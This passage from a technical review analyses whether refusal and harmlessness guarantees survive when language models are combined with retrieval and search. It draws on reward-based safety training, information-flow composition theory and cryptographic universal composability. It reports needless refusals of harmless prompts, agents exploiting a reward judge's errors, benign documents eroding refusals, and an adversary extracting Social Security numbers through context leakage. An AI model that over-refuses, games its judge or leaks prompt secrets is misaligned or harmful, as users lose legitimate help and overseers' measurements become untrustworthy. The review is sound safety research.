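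Yang and colleagues also tried a repair. They found a direction in the model's internal state that separates harmful queries from harmless ones, and reduced the reward whenever a query moved towards the harmful side. This brought query safety back to the level of the instruction-tuned model, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. But that level was low, and under the adversarial test the repaired Qwen scored 39.7 and the repaired Llama 24.8. The researchers checked for side effects only by measuring accuracy on ordinary factual questions, which doesn't test whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

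### Adding safety to the reward

*SafeSearch* puts safety into the training directly. Its researchers mixed about 79,000 factual questions with about 12,000 harmful requests. For factual questions, the reward depended on the right answer. For harmful requests, and leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, it was

$$0.5\left(s + 0.01\sum_t 0.9^{\,t-1} v_t\right)$$

Here *s* is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and ranges from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a full and helpful reply) for a safe one. Each search query adds $v_t = 1$ if a judge model labels it safe and $v_t = -3.5$ if not. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 therefore earns 1.505 after one safe search and about 1.483 after one unsafe search.

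The table gives results for the 7-billion Qwen model. The harmful questions come from the Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), which the Bloomberg researchers also used, and from StrongREJECT. The next column gives accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA, and the last shows how often the agents refused 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| System | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Correct, TriviaQA | Needless refusals |
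|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% | – |
| Documents always added | 44.3% | 51.0% | 48.8% | – |
| Agent without extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% | 5.4% |
| Agent trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent trained for accuracy and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 54.9% | 12.1% |

Safety training cut the harmful rate by more than 90% compared with accuracy training, and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed the same. Needless refusals rose from 1.0% to 12.1%. When the researchers gave every safe answer the same reward, needless refusals reached 27.3%, presumably because a refusal then received the same reward as a useful answer.

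Removing the reward for queries, which looks small, raised the harmful rate on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9%. One reason may be that training assigns this reward at the end of each query, so it identifies the step that went wrong. Filters helped much less. In the accuracy-trained agent, blocking unsafe queries lowered the harmful rate on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 31.7%.

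Accuracy training did not always increase harm. The training results in the table are for an algorithm called PPO. When the agent was trained for accuracy with GRPO instead, its harmful rate on RRB was 23.0%, lower than the untrained agent's 29.1%. Yang and colleagues found GRPO more damaging than PPO, but they measured the safety of the agent's queries under their adversarial test. The choice of algorithm therefore matters, but the two studies don't show which is safer in general.

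### What a lower measured rate can establish

The judge that scored the harmful rates in *SafeSearch* had also supplied the training rewards, and an agent can score well with such a judge partly by learning to exploit the judge's errors. The researchers therefore rescored the agents with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels 94.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the original judge. The safety-trained agent's harmful rate rose from 2.2% to 7.2% on RRB, from 0.2% to 5.9% on StrongREJECT, and from 1.9% to 15.7% on a third set, made up of adversarial prompts. These rates are still about 80% to 85% below those of the accuracy-trained agent under the same judge, so safety training still reduced harm, but by less than the original scores indicated.

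The benefit also depended on the model. The same method left the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with harmful rates of 14.3% on RRB and 15.0% on StrongREJECT, even when scored by the original judge.

StrongREJECT has 313 questions, which is too few to rule out rare failures. An agent that passed all of them once could still fail on nearly 1% of similar questions. That estimate also applies only when the agent retrieves similar documents. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over the training questions and the documents retrieved for them, which in this case came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If an operator connects the agent to the open web, the documents change, and so do the later queries that the agent bases on them.

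Training can't cover every context. A collection of 21 million passages, about the size that Yang and colleagues used, contains roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ different sets of three passages, and an agent may read several sets before it answers. Training may still generalise well to unseen sets, and the results on RRB and StrongREJECT suggest that it does to some extent, since the harmful training requests came from neither. But these results only help estimate how often the agent fails, and they can't guarantee that it will refuse in an untested context. If the operator later trains the same agent for better search accuracy, the measured failure rate may no longer apply.

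## When security properties survive composition: results on information flow

Tests cannot cover every context that a searching agent might meet, but a proof about the parts of a system can sometimes cover every run of the whole. Computer scientists worked out when such proofs are possible, mainly for concurrent programs and for government computers that handle both secret and public data. Whether a proof is possible depends on the property and on how the parts are connected.

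### Promises that rest on assumptions

Few components behave well in every environment. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a circuit that is designed for a 0 or a 1 on its input wire and may do anything if the voltage is halfway between. The paper therefore uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which specifies a component with an assumption *E* about what it receives and a guarantee *M* about what it does. The assumption doesn't restrict what the component actually receives. A keyboard program may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but it can't stop people from doing so, and its guarantee no longer applies when they do.

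Abadi and Lamport's composition principle states when a whole system guarantees *M* under the assumption *E*:

1. If every component keeps its own guarantee, the system satisfies *M*.
2. If the outside world satisfies *E* and every component keeps its guarantee, then every component's assumption is true.
3. Every component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption is true.

This reasoning can work even though it looks circular, with each component's good behaviour depending on the others behaving well. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows why with two tiny programs. One keeps copying the number *d* into *c*, the other keeps copying *c* into *d*, and both numbers start at 0. The first program guarantees that *c* stays 0 as long as *d* does, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both numbers at 0 forever, because whichever program changed its number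 first would break its guarantee while its assumption was still true.

The argument fails if "stays 0" becomes "eventually becomes 1". Each program still meets its guarantee, since it will copy a 1 if the other number ever becomes 1. But when they run together, both numbers stay at 0. A number that never becomes 1 doesn't violate the property at any particular moment, so neither program violates it first. Abadi and Lamport's theorem therefore mainly requires the assumptions to be trace-safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite moment.

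The theorem also covers only trace properties. It therefore excludes invariance of refusal, which compares a run with documents to a run without them.

### Noninterference

The best-known property that compares runs is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for deterministic systems with secret and public users. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, summarise it as a test: delete all the secret inputs from a run, and the public outputs must stay the same. Clarkson and Schneider write this as a condition on the set *T* of a system's traces:

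$$\forall t \in T \;\; \exists t' \in T: \quad \text{secretInputs}(t') = \text{none} \;\wedge\; \text{publicEvents}(t') = \text{publicEvents}(t)$$

Suppose a payroll program takes in secret salaries and prints a public staff notice, with "overtime suspended" on it whenever the wage bill passes a limit. No notice contains a salary, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with any individual notice. The program still violates noninterference, because a different set of salaries could have produced a different notice.

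Noninterference, which can keep a secret from an observer, can also protect a decision from untrusted input. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, mentions the requirement that what low-level users type must not affect what high-level users see. In a retrieval system, the untrusted input would be the documents and the protected output would be the decision to refuse. Applying noninterference to the whole response would make retrieval pointless, since the documents are supposed to change what the model writes. Invariance of refusal is weaker even than noninterference for the decision alone, because it covers only benign documents and lets them turn an answer into a refusal.

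### Two outputs that reveal a secret only together

Properties like noninterference can hold for each part and fail for the whole, as happened with the two programs that split a secret number between them. A version with single bits shows why. Exclusive-or, written ⊕, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Let *s* be a secret bit and *r* the result of a fair coin flip. One program publishes *s* ⊕ *r* and another publishes *r*.

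| Secret *s* | Coin *r* | First program publishes | Second program publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Again, neither output reveals anything on its own, but anyone who sees both can calculate (*s* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *r* = *s*.

The leak occurs because both programs use the same coin flip. If each flipped its own coin, the two outputs together would reveal nothing about the secret, and proofs about the separate programs would carry over to the pair. A designer could also have caught the problem by treating *r* as secret. The second program would then fail the security test on its own, because it copies a secret input to a public output. Whether the separate programs count as secure depends on which values the designer chose to protect.

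A single device can leak in the same way if someone connects its output to its input. Suppose it takes two secret bits, *a* and *b*, flips a coin *r*, publishes *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*, and sends *r* out on a secret channel. The published bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever *a* and *b* are. Connecting the secret channel to the second input makes *b* = *r*, so the device publishes *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*, which is *a*. Its security depended on the unstated assumption that whoever chose *b* did not know *r*.

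### A secure system with an insecure refinement

Programmers usually start from a loose design and make it more specific, a process called refinement. The refined program does only things that the design allowed, so refinement can't break a trace property. If every run of the design was acceptable, every run of the refined program is too.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement need not preserve properties that compare runs. In their example, a system chooses unpredictably between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit *h*. The system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 are possible whatever *h* is. But a program that always prints *h* refines this system by removing the other two choices, and it reveals the secret every time.

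The original system is not very secure either. If it makes each of the three choices equally often, its output matches the secret two times out of three. It still satisfies the policy, which restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. Researchers call such properties possibilistic, and most composition theorems for systems that make unpredictable choices are about them.

### Two secure machines that leak when connected

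Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies only to deterministic systems, so researchers looked for definitions that also cover nondeterministic ones. One was nondeducibility, which Brackin and colleagues call deducibility security. It requires that someone who sees only the public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing rather than information flow.

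Nondeducibility does not survive composition. McCullough, a researcher on the Romulus project, showed this with two machines. Machine A can receive and send secret messages at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then announces whether the total number of secret messages sent and received so far was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages A received, because A could always have sent one more of its own and changed the answer. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it.

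The machines can be connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both machines then count every message that passes between them. If they exchange three messages and nothing arrives from outside, both output "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, A outputs "even" and B outputs "odd". A public observer who sees different outputs therefore knows that at least one secret message came from outside. The connected system violates nondeducibility even though each machine satisfies it on its own.

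*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposes a stricter property, restrictiveness, which does survive such connections. It constrains the machine's internal state as well as its outputs. A secret input must not change anything in the state that could affect later public behaviour, so the machine must respond to the next public input as if the secret one had never arrived. Machine B fails this test because a secret message arriving just before "stop" changes its answer.

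The proof that restrictiveness composes compares two copies of the combined system that start in equivalent states, meaning states that differ only in secret information. When machine A sends a message in one copy, it can behave in the other copy so that any difference in what it sends is secret, because A is restrictive. Machine B therefore receives equivalent inputs in both copies, and because B is also restrictive, its states in the two copies stay equivalent. The same argument applies to every later message between the machines.

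### Which connections preserve which properties

To find out what had gone wrong in examples like these, McLean distinguished three ways of connecting two systems. In a product, they run side by side without exchanging messages. In a cascade, the output of one becomes the input of the other. Feedback adds to the cascade a return path from the second system to the first.

McLean noticed that the possibilistic properties all have the same form, which mathematicians call closure. Each requires that if certain runs are possible, another run that mixes their events is possible too. The table shows what each property requires and whether a composed system has it when both component systems do.

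| Property | Run that must be possible | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | One run's secret events with any other run's public events | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Any run with all its secret events removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | One run's secret inputs with any other run's public events | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Generalized noninference | Any run's public events without any secret inputs | Yes | Yes | Not always |

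Feedback can prevent a security property from composing because the mixed run that the property requires may not be possible in the combined system. In a cascade, the second system only has to accept what the first one sends. With feedback, the first system must also accept the second's reply, the second must accept the response to that reply, and so on. Separability avoids this problem, but it suits only systems in which public events never affect secret ones.

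Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and found a way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

Connecting machines in a loop can also create a leak, even if each machine alone leaks nothing to an observer who takes probabilities into account. McLean describes two machines that each announce "nothing to cancel" half the time when they are idle, meaning they have no secret message to process. Each works so fast that it is always idle when someone checks, so secret activity doesn't change the odds. In a loop, however, the machines pass a secret message back and forth endlessly, and one of them is always busy. Both make the announcement at the same time 25% of the time if there is no secret message, but never if there is one. McLean puts the leak at about 0.17 bits per signal, so a malicious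 program could send out one secret bit with roughly every six signals.

But a proof is still possible with feedback, as restrictiveness already showed. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derived most of the known results from a single lemma. The proof changes the secret events in each part's run, repairs the run so that it is possible again, and then merges the two repaired runs. This is easiest when a repair in one part has no effect on the other, and hard with feedback, because each repair may require another. Mantel also found a new property that survives any connection and is weaker than forward correctability, which another researcher had thought was the weakest of its type. Finally, Mantel showed that a component that takes no part in publicly visible events automatically satisfies most of these properties, so engineers can often add one without verifying it.

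### When silence gives something away

Avoiding feedback isn't always enough. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied progress-insensitive noninterference, a property enforced by six practical program-checking tools, including Jif and SPARK Examiner. It forbids secrets from changing a program's public outputs but allows them to determine whether the program produces any more. Programmers find this allowance convenient because a loop that depends on a secret may never finish.

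Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's counterexample consists of two short programs. The first reads a secret number and publishes 0 if it is even and nothing if it is odd. The second always publishes 1. Each satisfies the property on its own, because the secret affects only whether the first program publishes anything, which the property allows. When the two run in parallel under a fair scheduler, which eventually runs every program, they can publish 0 and then 1 if the number is even, but only 1 if it is odd. The secret can therefore change the first public output, which the property forbids.

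These programs exchange no messages, so feedback can't be the cause. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that the property also fails in fair cascades. It survives only if the scheduler may leave a program unscheduled forever, because the pair can then produce no output when an output would reveal a secret. A stricter property, under which secrets may not affect progress either, survives with and without fair scheduling. The only exception they found was a program whose every output is fed directly back to it as input, and adding a queue to the loop restored the property.

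### Single-pass retrieval is a cascade

In ordinary RAG, the retriever sends its output to the model and receives nothing back, so the system is a cascade. The user's question also goes directly to the model, which McLean's theory allows. The composition theorems don't explain why retrieval made models less safe in the experiments, because the models lacked the required safety property even before retrieval was added.

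In the terms of the composition principle, developers tested the guarantee "refuses harmful questions" under the assumption "the prompt contains no documents". Switching on the retriever makes that assumption false, so the second condition fails and the principle can't be used to predict what the system will do. In McCullough's example, by contrast, both machines had the property, but the system formed by connecting them did not.

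If a model satisfied invariance of refusal, no theorem about cascades would be necessary, because that property already covers any benign documents a retriever might fetch.

Failure rates are almost as easy to combine. The system's unsafe-response rate can't exceed the model's rate with benign documents plus the share of questions for which the retriever fetches documents that aren't benign. In the Bloomberg test, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of questions when the passages were labelled safe, and 5.3% of the retrieved sets weren't labelled safe. The ceiling is therefore 13.2%, and the measured rate was 9.2%. This ceiling holds only because the 7.9% was measured with documents. Using the 0.3% measured without documents would have given 5.6%, well below the system's measured rate.

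### A searching agent is a feedback loop

A searching agent's loop is feedback in McLean's sense, so the theorems about feedback are relevant. They have different consequences for harmlessness and invariance of refusal.

The rule that no run ever gives harmful help is a trace-safety property, and assume-guarantee reasoning can establish it even when the model and retriever each depend on the other's output. Suppose the model never writes a harmful query or answer as long as every document so far has been benign, and the retriever returns only benign documents as long as every query so far has been harmless. Neither can be the first to break its guarantee, so the agent would never give harmful help, however many searches it made.

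In practice, neither guarantee holds. In the kidnapping example from *SafeSearch*, a harmless query returned descriptions of kidnappers' methods, and the Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained to search wrote unsafe queries itself. These failures would matter even without a loop, but the loop can make them worse because a bad document can lead to a bad query, which can return more bad documents.

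Invariance of refusal is defined by comparing runs, so the first-to-break argument doesn't apply. Restrictiveness suggests requiring that each new batch of benign documents leave the model as ready to refuse as it was before. If that holds at every step, it holds for the whole search. A test that pastes documents into a single prompt doesn't establish this, because an agent's context also contains the queries it has already written. Nawal and colleagues' experiment with identical pages suggests that a model's earlier actions matter too.

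Small losses can also add up. If each batch lowers the probability of refusal by at most $\delta$, *k* batches can lower it by as much as $k\delta$. With a loss of one percentage point per batch, 20 searches could take a model from 95% refusal to 75%. A tester would need roughly 8,000 responses in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the first drop, from 95% to 94%. A total loss of $k\delta$ is only the worst case, and in the one model that Yu and colleagues tested this way, most of the loss came with the first page.

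### Where the analogy stops

Abadi and Lamport's third condition requires a component to keep its guarantee in every run that satisfies its assumption. A person can check this for a program that copies one number into another, but nobody can yet check it for refusal in a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than written rules. Testers can estimate how often the model fails and add failure rates as above, but each rate applies only to contexts like the ones they tested.

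Possibilistic noninterference is too weak to be useful for language models. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, so the set of possible responses is the same with and without documents. The model therefore satisfies the property even if the documents cut its probability of refusing from 99% to 1%. Setting the temperature to 0 is a refinement like the one in Clarkson and Schneider's example. It leaves only one of the possible responses, and that response may well depend on the documents. A useful guarantee would need a probabilistic version of the property, which most of the theorems here do not cover.

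The theorems also assume a definition of which events are secret and when two outputs are the same. A computer can check both by reading labels and comparing text, but no such procedure exists for harm. Judge models differ in what they classify as harmful, so a system could satisfy a guarantee under one judge and violate it under another. To prove that the retriever satisfies its part of the guarantee, an engineer would first need a definition of harm precise enough to check for every pair of question and document.

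## What cryptography requires before it promises security in any context

The designer of a protocol, a set of rules for how computers exchange messages, usually doesn't know what other programs will run beside it on the internet. Similarly, the developer of a language model doesn't know what documents it will later receive. Cryptographers have worked on their version of this problem since the late 1980s. They now have a definition of security that holds in any surroundings, and they know fairly precisely what it requires. Unlike most of the theorems on information flow, the definition takes probabilities into account.

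### A proof that leaks when it runs twice

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret, such as the solution to a hard equation, and the verifier learns nothing else. Canetti, in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, describes a classic counterexample, which goes back to Goldreich, Krawczyk and Feige, in which such a protocol fails when two sessions run at once. It takes an ordinary zero-knowledge protocol and adds an exchange of puzzles at the end. The prover can solve any puzzle. The verifier can create puzzles but can't solve them, or even tell a correct solution from a random one. The added steps are:

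1. The prover sends a random puzzle.
2. The verifier replies with a proposed solution and a puzzle of its own.
3. If the proposed solution is correct, the prover reveals the secret. Otherwise, the prover sends a solution to the verifier's puzzle.

A single session is safe. The verifier has almost no chance of solving the prover's puzzle, so the secret stays hidden. The verifier receives the solution instead, which is useless because it looks like a random string to the verifier.

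Now suppose a dishonest verifier opens two sessions and waits for a puzzle in each. In the first session, the verifier sends a wrong solution and passes off the puzzle from the second session as its own. The prover solves it. The verifier submits that solution in the second session, and the prover reveals the secret.

The protocol protects the secret against every possible verifier in a single session but loses that protection when two sessions run in parallel, so testing one session at a time would never reveal the flaw. Some zero-knowledge protocols stay secure in parallel, and this example is contrived. But the example still proves that meeting the usual definition of zero knowledge doesn't guarantee security under composition.

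Commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, can fail in a more natural way. In Pedersen's scheme, a bidder in an auction commits to a bid *x* by publishing $c = g^x h^r$, where *g* and *h* are public elements of a mathematical group and *r* is a random number. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals *x* and *r*. Nobody can work out *x* from *c* beforehand, and under a standard assumption the bidder can't open *c* to a different bid later. But a rival can copy *c* and multiply it by *g*:

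$$c \cdot g = g^{x+1} h^r$$

This is a valid commitment to *x* + 1. The rival doesn't know *x* yet, but once the first bidder reveals *x* and *r*, the rival reveals *x* + 1 and *r* and wins. The commitment was secret and binding, as its designer had proved. The auction also needed the bids to be independent, a requirement that doesn't arise when there is only one commitment.

### Comparing a protocol with an ideal one

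A designer who lists the required properties one by one can therefore miss some. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, avoided such lists by comparing a protocol with an imaginary one that is secure by design. The definition, universal composability (UC), has these ingredients:

- The ideal functionality *F* is a trusted program that specifies the task. For commitment, it accepts a number from one party, tells the other party only that it holds a number, and discloses the number when the first party asks it to.
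- The real protocol π has no trusted program. The parties send each other messages, and an adversary *A* may read these messages and control some of the parties.
- The simulator *S* replaces the adversary in the ideal version. It receives only the information that *F* gives it, and it has to reproduce everything the adversary could bring about in the real version.
- The environment *E* represents the rest of the world, including users and other protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with the adversary or simulator at any time. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which version it was connected to.

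The protocol UC-realises *F* if

$$\forall A\; \exists S\; \forall E: \quad \left|\Pr[\text{real}_n(\pi, A, E) = 1] - \Pr[\text{ideal}_n(F, S, E) = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

The difference in probabilities is the environment's advantage. The security parameter *n* is typically the length of a key, and negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant *c*. All the programs must run in polynomial time, which excludes an attacker who tries every key.

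An attacker who gains something from the real protocol could then have gained the same from *F*. For commitment, this rules out the rival's trick, because *F* gives the rival nothing to multiply.

An earlier definition of security also compared a protocol with a trusted party. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) proves a composition theorem for that definition, but the theorem holds only if one subroutine runs at a time. In an equivalent form of the definition, the environment communicates with the adversary only before and after a session. UC lets them communicate throughout, so it covers attacks that carry information from one unfinished session into another, as the dishonest verifier did.

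### Replacing one instance at a time

Canetti's composition theorem applies to any protocol ρ that uses *F* as a subroutine, possibly many times at once. If π UC-realises *F*, then no efficient environment can detect the replacement of every instance of *F* with a run of π, provided a suitable simulator replaces the adversary. An engineer can therefore analyse ρ as if its subroutines were perfect, without knowing what else will run beside it.

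The proof replaces the instances one at a time. Suppose that ρ uses *m* of them, and let $H_j$ be the system in which the first *j* instances are real and the others ideal. Then $H_0$ is entirely ideal and $H_m$ entirely real. If an environment *E* can tell these two apart with advantage *a*, then

$$a \le \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\Pr[E(H_j) = 1] - \Pr[E(H_{j-1}) = 1]\right|$$

At least one term in this sum must be *a*/*m* or more. The two systems in that term differ only in instance *j*. We can therefore build a new environment that runs *E*, ρ and all the other instances internally, leaving only instance *j* outside. This environment distinguishes a single run of π from *F* with an advantage of at least *a*/*m*. Since π UC-realises *F*, that advantage must be negligible. The number of instances grows at most polynomially, so *a* is negligible too.

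The new environment has to pass messages between instance *j* and the others while they are all running. The proof would fail under the earlier definition, which doesn't allow this.

### What the guarantee costs

Standard methods of encryption, digital signatures and key exchange can meet the UC definition. So can protocols for practically any other task, if most of the participants are honest. But without some trusted setup, no protocol between two parties who distrust each other can UC-realise commitment, coin tossing or zero-knowledge proof.

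In a commitment protocol, *F* must receive the number as soon as a party commits to it. If that party is dishonest, the simulator has to work out the number from the messages. In older proofs, the simulator could rewind the adversary and try different messages, but it can't rewind an environment that represents the rest of the world. If the simulator could read the number from the messages alone, the real receiver could too, and the commitment wouldn't be secret.

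A trusted setup gives the simulator an advantage that the real parties lack. One kind is a public random string that no participant has inside information about. In the security proof, the simulator generates this string and keeps secret information that lets it open the commitments. In another kind, parties register their public keys with an authority and show that they hold the matching secret keys.

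The composition theorem assumes that each subroutine exchanges data with the rest of the system only through the program that called it. Sessions that share state, such as a signing key, break this assumption. Canetti describes two solutions: the designer can use a stronger definition in which the shared component also interacts with arbitrary other protocols, or prove that the component behaves like a set of independent copies. For a shared random string, the general results hold only if every protocol uses it in a prescribed way.

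Weakening the definition can remove the need for a trusted setup, but only by giving up some security. Canetti shows that any definition that preserves the basic level of security with every possible calling protocol implies UC. Lindell proved in 2003 that security under general concurrent composition is equivalent to a variant of UC in which the simulator may depend on the environment. The need for a trusted setup therefore comes from demanding full security in every context, not from the details of Canetti's definition. Some relaxed definitions, which let the simulator run for longer than polynomial time, still compose. Under stronger assumptions about which problems are hard, protocols can meet these definitions for any task using only authenticated messages. However, the guarantee is meaningful only if *F* and the calling protocol would both withstand an attacker with as much computing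 time as the simulator.

UC is also linked to hyperproperties, the conditions on sets of runs that include invariance of refusal. The link comes from research on robust compilation, which asks which properties of a program survive when a compiler translates it into another language and someone links the result with hostile code. An earlier proof covered perfect UC, in which the real and ideal versions behave identically. It showed that π realises *F* in this sense exactly when some compiler turns *F* into π and preserves every hyperproperty in every context. The hostile code corresponds to the adversary, and the code linked with the original program corresponds to the simulator. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti, 2024) extends the equivalence to ordinary UC, which considers only efficient programs and allows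 undetectable differences. The paper also checks the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and uses the equivalence to verify parts of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks. If a model perfectly UC-realised a functionality that satisfied invariance of refusal, the model would satisfy it too, whatever surrounded it.

### An ideal functionality for harmless answering

Could anyone write such a specification for a language model? A candidate, $F_H$, might work as follows:

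1. The environment supplies an instruction *i*, documents *D* and a question *q*.
2. $F_H$ passes them to the simulator, which proposes a response *r*.
3. If harm(*q*, *D*, *r*) = 0, $F_H$ outputs *r*. Otherwise it outputs a refusal.

The simulator proposes the response because $F_H$ would otherwise have to specify the exact wording of every answer, and any difference in style would distinguish the real model from $F_H$. Canetti's framework allows the simulator to influence a functionality's output in this way. $F_H$ therefore requires only harmlessness, and a system that refuses everything realises it.

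Finding a simulator is easy because it can run the model and propose whatever the model writes. The real and ideal versions then behave identically until the model gives harmful help. Let $h_{\max}$ be the highest probability of harmful help on any prompt that the environment can produce. An environment that asks *m* questions can tell the two versions apart with an advantage of at most $m\,h_{\max}$. Conversely, an environment that has found a prompt with a high probability of harmful help can send it and check the response. $F_H$ never outputs harmful help, so a harmful response reveals the real model, whatever simulator we choose.

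A model thus realises $F_H$ only if no efficient program can find a prompt on which it has a non-negligible chance of giving harmful help. This is nearly the same as requiring the model to be harmless on every prompt, but it covers only prompts that someone could find. The composition theorem can't turn a low unsafe-response rate on bare questions into a guarantee for retrieval, because its premise already requires the model to be harmless with any set of documents that someone could find.

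The word "negligible" is also a problem, because a cryptographer can lengthen a key until the chance of failure is as small as anyone wants, but a trained language model has no comparable setting. We could replace negl(*n*) with a fixed bound, but the failures would add up. If $h_{\max}$ were one in a million, a service that answered ten million questions a day could give harmful help up to ten times a day on average. Künnemann and colleagues generalise their result to any equivalence relation between behaviours, but "differs by at most one in a million" isn't an equivalence relation, because many small differences can add up to a large difference.

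### Who decides what counts as harm

$F_H$ is a program, so it needs a computable definition of harm. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) assume one exists. They represent acceptable behaviour with a predicate φ, which takes a prompt, its context and the result, and returns true or false. They acknowledge that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system.

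They use φ to define security as a game. In one version, the attacker sees the trained model, chooses the prompt and context, and wins if the result violates φ. They then prove a composition theorem for a generator that proposes responses and a filter that accepts or rejects them. If one is secure for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, the combined system is secure for both.

The theorem justifies designing the two parts separately, but if the attacker may choose the context, it requires both parts to be secure already with any documents. Security is also relative here. Villa and colleagues call a system *p*-complete if it gives a valid result with probability at least *p* for any prompt and context picked by an efficient procedure that doesn't see the model. The attacker's advantage is the failure rate in the game minus 1 − *p*. If *p* is one half and the system fails half the time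 under attack, the attacker's advantage is zero and the system counts as secure. The theorem is therefore informative about harm only when *p* is close to 1, and nobody has shown that it is for a large model.

An operator could make harm computable by choosing a judge model and defining harm as whatever it flags. A system that replaces every response the judge flags with a refusal then realises $F_H$ perfectly, whatever documents it is given. But the guarantee covers only the harm that the judge flags. ShieldGemma missed nearly all the responses about fraud that LlamaGuard flagged in RAG-Safety-Bench, so a system proved harmless by ShieldGemma's standard could still give a lot of advice on fraud.

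Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found an even larger disagreement. Changing only the judge model made the measured success rate of one attack on language models range from 6% to 88%. They replaced the direct question "Did this response fulfil the request?" with a game inspired by semantic security, a standard definition for encryption. A model is given only the response and reconstructs the request it appears to answer. Another query then identifies which, if any, of the reconstruction and similar decoy requests matches the original. This reduced the range across judges from 82 percentage points to 12.

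Davis and colleagues also prove how far the game can be off. Let *r* be the share of responses from which the game recovers the request, corrected for errors in the comparison, and let *f* be the share that truly fulfil it. If at most a fraction α of fulfilling responses hide the request, and at most a fraction β of the others reveal it, then

$$\frac{r - \beta}{1 - \beta} \le f \le \frac{r}{1 - \alpha}$$

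For example, if *r* = 30%, α = 40% and β = 5%, the true share is between about 26% and 50%. The proof assumes a perfect procedure for deciding whether two requests mean the same thing. The test set fixes which requests are harmful before the game begins. The game makes it easier to measure whether the user got what they asked for, which is one part of harm, but it doesn't provide the definition that $F_H$ requires.

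### Any documents, in one shared prompt

The environment in universal composability (UC) may choose any documents, including text that an attacker has optimised to defeat refusals. Many models fail even without optimised text. Ordinary encyclopedia passages were enough in the Bloomberg test, and a UC environment could reuse those prompts.

We could limit the guarantee to systems whose environment supplies only benign documents, but some component would have to enforce that limit, and a fast filter can't do so in every case. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve however many processors work on them. Under this assumption, it proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This rules out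 a fast filter that works for every model and every prompt. The proof uses a specially constructed model and hostile prompts, so it doesn't show that filters fail on encyclopedia articles.

The prompt is also shared state. The instruction, documents, question and any earlier conversation all enter the same computation, so a passage fetched for one purpose can influence everything else the model writes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret in its prompt, its harmless outputs carried some information about the secret. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning used this leakage to extract full Social Security numbers from agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment shows that refusing to reveal part of a prompt does not keep that part from influencing the model's other outputs,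 though it doesn't measure whether models give harmful help.

Canetti's second solution for shared state would require the prompt to behave like a set of independent copies, one for each task, and nobody has proved that a language model's prompt behaves this way. An operator can come closer by running each task in a separate model call with a fresh prompt. But this can't separate a question from the documents needed to answer it, because the model has to read them together.

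### What the narrower proofs cover

Cryptographic definitions work for language models when the task is narrow enough to specify. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) compares real and ideal versions of a protocol in which a server runs a model on encrypted data. In the ideal version, a simulator that never receives the client's data encrypts zeros instead. If the server can't tell the two versions apart, it has learned nothing beyond an agreed set of facts about the computation. The theorem doesn't cover timing or memory access, and it assumes that the client never visibly reacts to a decrypted value, even by trying again.

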